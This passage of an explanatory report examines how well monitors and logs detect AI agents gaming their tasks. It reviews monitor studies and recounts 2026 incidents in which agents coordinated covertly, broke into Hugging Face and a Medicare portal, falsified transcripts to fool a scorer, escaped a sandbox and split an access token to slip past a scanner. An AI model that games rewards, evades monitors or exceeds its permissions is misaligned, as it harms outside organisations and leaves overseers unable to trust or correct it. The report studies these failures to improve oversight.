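Suppose 2 percent of a company's 100,000 runs involve gaming. That makes 2,000 gaming runs and 98,000 honest ones. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the monitor flags 4,900 honest runs. If it reads complete transcripts, it also catches about 1,650 of the gaming runs, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. If it reads only the actions, it catches 880, and about 15 percent of its flags are correct.

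If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, the 6,550 flags from complete transcripts would take nearly 1,100 hours. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more gaming.

The same monitor is much more useful where gaming is common. GPT-5.4 cheated in about 14 percent of its runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 11,500 correct flags and 4,300 wrong ones in 100,000 runs. So a monitor that works well in evaluations can still overwhelm its reviewers with wrong flags in everyday use.

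How many gaming runs a monitor needs to catch depends on what the company wants to do about them. The company has to find every affected run to undo the damage, but it may need only one clear example of each exploit to repair a faulty reward. If a monitor catches 44 percent of gaming runs and each catch is independent, it has a 99.7 percent chance of flagging at least one of ten runs that use the same trick. The catches may not be independent, however, because a monitor that fails to recognise a trick once may well miss it every time.

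### Honest failures and unfamiliar tricks

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested this with an agent that has to match four orders with their delivery records. Its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list, marking orders complete without checking the evidence, or adding orders that nobody asked for and completing those. For example, an agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 50 percent. If it adds and completes two more, it scores four out of six, or 67 percent.

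Kezendirane told the monitors about the first two tricks but not about padding. One monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught all ten scripted examples of the known tricks and flagged none of ten honest successes. It also flagged none of five padded runs, and none of 25 more in a repeat test. In the first test, it usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the run as an unfinished task. One version of its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without matching progress, which covers padding.

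A smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, did flag all 25 padded runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described actions that had not taken place, such as the agent removing orders from the list in the first test. A reviewer who followed those explanations would have looked for the wrong thing. When Kezendirane gave the small monitor extra evidence about how each action had changed the list, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

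People propose keeping records to catch exploits like padding, which the designers did not foresee. The log contained everything needed to recognise it. The evidence comes from one independent researcher, a simple task and two fairly weak monitors, so a stronger monitor might do better. But the result suggests that a monitor that can describe what an agent did will not necessarily recognise a new exploit.

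Kezendirane's main experiment concerned honest failure. An agent that records the wrong quantities by mistake and marks the orders complete also scores above its real progress, without gaming anything. Bercovich and colleagues used only successful honest runs, so they didn't test whether their monitor could distinguish honest failure from gaming.

In 60 runs of a small agent that was not prompted to cheat, Kezendirane found 14 attempts at a known trick and 35 honest failures. The table shows how well three detectors told the attempts from the failures. The AUC column leaves out the few failures in which the score was not too high.

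| Detector | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

With other instructions, the Llama monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but flagged 20 honest failures. The estimate for Gemini is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules check for the two known tricks. They needed no language model and did better than both monitors, but they couldn't detect padding.

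Long runs with many tool calls also seem harder to judge. Quan and colleagues tested six models on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets, leaving out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The best model had an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93 percent. Of the models that covered all six datasets, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets where agents used tools over many turns, and the share of gaming they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Those datasets also differed in their tasks and types of cheating, so length may not be the cause. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

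### When a transcript isn't enough

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result in *BenchShield* than Bercovich and colleagues did. Zheng's team gave a language model the task, transcript and outcome of each run and asked whether the agent had gamed the task. The model judged 36 percent of the runs correctly, missing 65 percent of the gaming runs and flagging 62.5 percent of the honest ones. The paper describes a sample of 40 trajectories, but these percentages give whole numbers of runs only if it means 40 of each kind, with 26 gaming runs missed and 25 honest runs flagged.

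The monitor was right less often than a coin toss would have been. Chance may explain part of the gap, but with accuracy this far below 50 percent, something in the transcripts probably misled the monitor.

Zheng and colleagues' choice of runs may have made cheating harder to recognise. For their main experiment, they picked 60 tasks where inspecting the task's files could not settle whether the agent had cheated, and the transcript test seems to use the same material. Some of the honest agents in that experiment worked on tasks with an open loophole, so their transcripts could look suspicious even though they never used it. Bercovich and colleagues, in contrast, compared agents that they had told to cheat with agents that had solved the task normally. Their monitor also only had to rank the runs, whereas the one in *BenchShield* had to answer yes or no.

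Whether an agent gamed a task could also depend on facts outside the transcript. In one task, agents had to match telecom billing records belonging to the same customer. One agent built a method that did this using the records. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both earned the same reward. The transcript includes the download, but a monitor also needs information showing that the files held the answers and that the agent wasn't allowed to use them.

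Zheng and colleagues therefore also record what happens around the agent, such as which files the grader read and where the reward came from. With this evidence, their system reached a verdict in 126 of 144 runs, and 96 percent of those verdicts were correct. The figure is 95 percent without the 34 runs in which the agent just carried out the task's official solution. The comparison with 36 percent is not exact, because the full system could decline to answer and the two tests used different samples.

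They conclude that a trajectory alone does not carry enough signal for reliable detection. One of their cases suggests that this is too strong. An agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program also changed the robot's physical model so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass. No copy of the finished program survived, so the system reconstructed it from the edits in the transcript. The transcript contained the evidence, but using it required a specialised auditor with a narrow question about that one file.

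The full check costs $5 to $10 a run, or up to $1 million for 100,000 runs. A company could use a cheap monitor first and run the full check only on the 6,550 runs it flags, which would cost about $33,000 to $66,000. But the company would have to record the extra evidence for every run, because it couldn't know beforehand which ones the monitor would flag. Any gaming the monitor missed would stay undetected.

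### Monitoring a model from the inside

A developer can also monitor a model's internal states, the numbers its network computes while generating text. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained simple classifiers to recognise cheating from these numbers in Qwen3-8B, a small coding model. They used 173,561 runs in which the model wrote programs, received test results and revised its work. The classifiers reuse numbers the model has already computed, so monitoring takes a few milliseconds and can begin before the model finishes writing.

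| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B prompted to judge the work | 0.785 |
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.985 |
| Internal states | 0.987 |
| Internal states and file features together | 0.997 |

The combined monitor caught 99 percent of shortcuts and flagged 1 percent of honest runs. If it did as well on the 100,000 runs in the earlier example, it would produce about 1,980 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, which would be far better than the transcript monitor. However, the file features alone did almost as well as the internal states, which suggests that much of the cheating was easy to detect.

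The agent's instructions also make it hard to apply these results elsewhere. They told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. In the version where it couldn't edit the tests, they also said that a program could count as a success if it recognised the example inputs and printed the expected answers. A model that does this is arguably following its instructions. With milder wording, it took such shortcuts in only about 1 percent of runs. Jiang and colleagues tested detection on one other small model and acknowledge that they haven't measured accuracy in deployed agents. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which most customers and regulators don't have.

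A monitor trained only on successful exploits learns to classify failed attempts as honest, such as a run in which the agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails. In experiments where agents could edit the tests, monitors trained this way had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 for recognising attempts. Monitors trained on attempts, whether or not they succeeded, scored above 0.94.

### Comparing thousands of records

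Some gaming is almost impossible to recognise in a single record. One answer that includes praise for its own thoroughness looks normal, and the problem becomes clear only when thousands of answers begin to include similar praise. The detector in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore reads the log of a whole training run. Each entry holds the training step, the prompt, the answer, its score and the rubric. The detector is a language-model agent that compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears and narrows down when it began.

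The researchers added a known bias to the grader in each run, such as a bonus for self-praise, so they could calculate roughly when the model began to exploit it. They didn't tell the detector which bias to look for. Over six runs, the best version of the detector misjudged the start of the gaming by an average of 20 training steps. Most of that error came from one run in which the gaming developed so gradually that the reference range for its start is 142 steps wide. Two simpler monitors, which judged the model's reasoning one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

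This is better evidence than the padding test that a detector can discover a trick nobody has named, as long as it has many records to compare. But the researchers used one small model and added only one bias at a time, whereas real graders have several overlapping biases. Gaming occurred in all six runs, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms during normal training.

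### What people have found in logs

The best practical evidence for reading logs comes from tests of agents' abilities. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports on 21,730 agent runs across a range of benchmarks, with logs totalling over 2.5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers used a language model to help analyse the logs from four of the benchmarks.

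Many agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and looked up the answers. Those answers would have counted as successes if only the scores had been checked. Agents also did things that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. The team found a serious bug in the software around the agent from the logs of another benchmark, TAU-bench, but only after paying for expensive evaluations.

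Some scores were too low. The instructions for one benchmark prohibited guessing, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was enough.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators would need to read logs even if benchmarks improved, but does not claim that log analysis is sufficient.

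*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests monitors on logs of agents doing machine-learning research. The monitor receives a run with every command numbered and must list the commands that were part of the hack. This list is more useful to a reviewer than a single score for the whole run because it shows where to start reading.

### How accurate are human reviewers?

People usually make the final decision about a flagged run, but we can learn little from the studies of monitors about how often those people are right. Jiang and colleagues had one person check 305 runs without seeing the existing labels, and that person's judgments matched 97 percent of the labels. A language model had produced most of the labels, and a different one helped the person read the code. Jiang and colleagues present this as a check on the labels, not a measure of their error rate. High agreement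 could also mean that the person and the models made the same mistakes.

Human reviewers can also lack the evidence they need. For *BenchShield*, Zheng and colleagues had people label 456 runs, some of which included attempts to exploit a loophole that the grader didn't have. The reviewers could judge those attempts only because the grader's output and the reward records had survived.

These reviewers also worked on research datasets in which cheating was common. An employee checking the flags in the 2 percent example would find three false alarms for every real case, and might start dismissing real cases too.

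### How much do companies monitor?

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR also examined how the four AI companies monitor their internal agents. It found that the monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR's summary doesn't give the share of agent activity that the companies monitor.

The share of runs that a company monitors matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If a company monitors half of its runs and catches 82 percent of the gaming in them, it catches 41 percent of the gaming overall, or less if gaming is more common in the runs it doesn't monitor. METR and Jiang et al. also found that monitors can be fooled.

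A company also has to keep its monitor up to date. In earlier experiments, METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside their main one and asked another model to flag the runs in which they pursued it. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A cheap monitor that works well this year may do worse when the company adopts a more capable agent.

### Is the chain of thought still informative?

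The exploits that Bercovich and colleagues collected are good evidence that written reasoning can help a monitor. Real incidents also provide evidence. For example, Ezell and colleagues described in 2025 an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to skip unit tests.

METR gives a more general reason to expect such reasoning to stay useful. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it generates, so it has to write down intermediate steps to carry out a long chain of reasoning. METR judged that the companies' most capable models in early 2026 could not do such long reasoning without their chains of thought. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work.

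This argument is stronger for elaborate schemes than for simple cheats, because an agent has to plan a lot to hide a large operation from its developer. The coding agent that replaced the expected price of 90 with 100 needed only one command, which it could have chosen with hardly any written reasoning.

Seeing the agent's reasoning doesn't help every monitor. When Quan and colleagues removed it from the transcripts, one strong model's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but a much smaller model's rose from 0.779 to 0.849. The reasoning may have distracted the smaller model or persuaded it too easily.

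The evidence from early 2026 may also be going out of date. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, as less monitorable. We can't tell from that description alone how much more gaming a monitor would miss. If written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will depend more on the agent's actions, the files it changes and the grader's records.

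## What did the records do in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is a useful test of recording because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and its security tools had raised alerts weeks earlier. Neither the transcripts nor the alerts stopped the attack, but investigators later used the records to work out how the agents had organised it, why they did it, and what in their training may have encouraged it.

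### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the target system protects. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified vulnerability per task and said that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

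ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the specified vulnerability gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. That is fewer than the estimate implies, so either the estimate is too high or models got some of the flags by other means. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

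OpenAI meant these agents to stay isolated from one another, as it does in most training runs and tests, but they found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

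Within hours of the first messages, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Submitting it would have been ordinary specification gaming. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

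The scoring may also have given agents little reason to give up. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays an argument by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They argue that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. This account is third-hand, but it fits the results from ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag a task for a person.

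### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI gives a detailed timeline in its incident report.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Reports no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Let the evaluation continue |
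| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic crashed the package server, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, repaired the weakness, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
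| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online | Told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

OpenAI therefore had usable information more than six weeks before the break-in. The people who handled the alert of 27 June knew about the message board and which evaluation was behind it. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board when the server crashed a week later. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports, however, that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. Both accounts can be true if the engineers who repaired the server knew more than their leaders. In either case, the agents had a new message board within about a day of the restart.

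The responders on 5 July treated the problem as a server break-in. They found the vulnerability, blocked it and reported it to the software's maker. That was sensible security work, but it left the agents with the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way around them.

Hugging Face detected the intruders before OpenAI did and cut off their access on 13 July. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf says the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the news site CTech. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives 9 to 13 July, presumably because those dates include the agents' preparations elsewhere.

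Hugging Face also had trouble finding a model that would read its logs. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then read them with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched the filters off. A company that relies on a language model to read its logs should check in advance that the model will read the logs of an attack.

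Hugging Face couldn't immediately tell from those logs whose agents had attacked it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first blamed unknown autonomous agents. OpenAI had transcripts of the same agents but wasn't looking for an attack on another company. Its alert of 19 July was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

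The companies made the connection by comparing their findings. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders had discovered. It also told OpenAI that the name of the package server had come up in its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to realise it was responsible.

### Would a better monitor have stopped the attack?

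OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research runs like these. It has since extended them, and claims that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is OpenAI's own estimate, and its report describes no test that supports it. The report also omits how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, because their agreement with the company didn't cover them.

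OpenAI tested a different safeguard, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. That is better evidence, but all the transcripts came from runs OpenAI already knew were bad, so the experiments can't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work.

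The estimate is still plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Other agents had doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues had a language model search all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a person. The search found between three and six real cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

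But a page to the security team is only another alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a tool raised an alert, and people traced it to the right evaluation but let the evaluation run. Another alert came on 5 July, six days before the break-in, so a day's extra notice would not have been the earliest warning. Much depends on what staff must do when they are paged, and OpenAI has since tried to settle that with new rules.

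### Reconstructing the attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. OpenAI did the same with a larger sample, and its result suggested that the 285 transcripts held only about 30 percent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, for any agent that had used the main board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, and the new total was about 1,300.

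The investigators then traced another 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They estimate that they have records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the transcripts still have small gaps, often because an agent's virtual computer was reset and part of its history disappeared.

The findings depended heavily on which transcripts the investigators saw. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report based on the first 285 transcripts would have left this out. The investigation also covers very little from before 7 July. Its official period began on 26 June, but the team saw just one transcript from the days before OpenAI replaced the package server.

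The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents with this as the main motive |
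|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Finding solutions, or transcripts of other agents' attempts | 89 | About 30 |

The labels are weak evidence because the team had no time to check them carefully, and an agent might well have wanted other agents' transcripts to learn about the scorer. But the agents already knew how to produce the flags, so stolen answers would have added little. Most of the messages on the board by 10 July were also about ways to trick the scorer. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate. Their explanation seems better. If it is right, hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

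Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions but don't print them in full, so outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found new examples of agents gaming their tasks during the training of the models involved.

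In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly. The copy earned a reward, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely.

Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took control of parts of the system it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI hadn't meant to set a task that couldn't be done in the normal way. It says it struggles to make sure that every task works at the scale of its training runs.

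OpenAI also reports that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system increased during one of them. It says the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Unauthorised communication had begun by 12 May, when an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents began to find such notes the next day.

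These discoveries strongly support keeping records, because a developer who had read the transcript of the copied library during training would have known that the task needed repair. But OpenAI made them only after its agents had attacked another company. It says hindsight helped its reviewers recognise the behaviour, so the same search in June might have found less.

The trends also don't prove that the faulty rewards caused the attack, because behaviour can become more common during training for other reasons, such as growing ability. OpenAI could separate these causes by training a similar model without the faulty tasks, as METR had suggested in July for such investigations, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe doing this. Training was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, so the evidence about it comes from OpenAI alone.

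### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified commands or results in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They think the true share is somewhat higher, because their automatic search missed at least one falsified transcript they knew about, and they can't rule out subtler changes. Some agents also tried to delete evidence that was already in their transcripts, apparently without success.

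OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This seems to conflict with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI handed over. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a separate log, or perhaps OpenAI was referring only to attempts it had noticed. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk's team hadn't seen OpenAI's before publication. Until OpenAI explains the difference, its claim deserves some caution.

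The reports agree that nearly all the tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, with little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents falsified their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, although no scorer ever did.

However, a search of all the transcripts found no agent trying to disguise its chain of thought from the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may never have learned to consider who might read their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. Agents that falsified an entry often wrote about it openly in their chains of thought, which helped the investigators.

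OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the server, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages beforehand. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they saw agents try to change messages but never succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the last few days.

### Who read the transcripts?

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person working full time would need nearly a century to read 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

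Wijk and colleagues say these analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description, and the analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the write-up, said it might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

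Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. They checked what they could by hand, and say no other method would have worked in the time they had.

The counts of messages and of agents on the board come mostly from simple text searches, so they are fairly reliable. But the findings on how many agents joined the attack and why depend on a language model's judgement of what each agent was doing.

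## Can errors be corrected once they are found?

If a reviewer reads the log of the discount repair and finds the edited test, the company still has to stop the agent, change the expected price back to 90, and look for other tests that the same command rewrote. If the run was part of training, the developer also has to repair the reward so that it no longer favors such edits. By then the agent may have learned to pass tests by refreshing the expected results, and changing that requires further training with the repaired reward.

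### How much harm happens before anyone stops the agent

The harm an agent does before somebody stops it is roughly

harm = (rate × delay × cost of undoing one action) + harm that nobody can undo

An agent that makes five unwanted changes a minute, about the pace of the automated actions that Hugging Face counted in July 2026, makes 150 changes in 30 minutes and 50,400 in a week. If a person needs five minutes to undo each one, the cleanup takes about 12 hours after a 30-minute delay and 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, after a week's delay.

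Permanent damage tends to grow the longer an agent runs before it is stopped. If an agent makes about 300 changes an hour and one in 100 is permanent, it leaves one or two permanent changes after half an hour and about 500 after a week. But an agent can publish a password in its first minute, and a fast response then prevents little of the harm.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set itself two 30-minute limits. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection and make 300 changes at the rate above. Neither limit covers the time before detection.

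The more important change is probably that staff now need proof that a severe alert is false before they let an evaluation continue. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue after an alert that was correct. The new rule would have prohibited this if the alert had counted as severe. When OpenAI published the rule, it was still working out which behaviours belong at which level of severity, and was still building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

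If severe alerts are often wrong, the rule will lead staff to halt experiments unnecessarily. It also gives them a reason to dismiss alerts quickly, since they have to halt an experiment whenever they can't dismiss an alert.

Stopping the agents in July took several steps. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. Ending a run also does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again.

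### Pausing a model and letting it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a correction that went better. The company had given a limited number of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, a kind of password, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

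OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory rather than single actions, because each step in a case like the split token can look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low-severity rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

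This is a good model of how to correct an agent, but there is little evidence that it worked. The replay covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the post gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI's responders linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. At that point, the company had not yet extended the same monitoring to its research runs.

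The submission to GitHub was also hard to take back. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak harmed nobody because it only revealed a better way to train a small model, but a password or a set of test answers could have spread just as fast.

### The Medicare portal

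In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal evaluation had the task of researching public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found that it could make the portal's server run commands without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

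The agent did this on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Most of the delay came afterwards.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery of it on 11 August | 54 days |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email on 10 September | 30 days |
| From the email to somebody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, reading it | About 36 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness on 15 September | 4 days |

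The discovery date comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The tabled documents show only that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, Australian time.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. No live alarm led to the discovery. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age. The government's systems had also missed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the intrusion might never have come to light without the company's email.

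The case strongly supports keeping records, because a search of old logs revealed an error that no alarm had caught. But OpenAI searched the logs because a different incident had embarrassed it, and nothing suggests that it would otherwise have looked in August.

The 30 days after the discovery are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They wrote to Services Australia's public mailbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour puts cases that affect outsiders on its "Slow Track". Announcing a weakness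 before its owner has repaired it invites other attackers, which is a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't justify keeping the owner waiting.

The formula for harm doesn't fit this case well, because the agent seems to have done very little after the first night. OpenAI found no sign that it had set up lasting access. The delay mattered because the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it, and the only people who could fix it didn't know about it.

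Kwon said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has incomplete information. It now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days, but a single case can't show that the improvement will last.

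Reviewing old logs is expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases on Australian government websites.

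In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports compulsory. Infobae notes that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control. A duty to report would shorten the 30 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

### Repairing the reward

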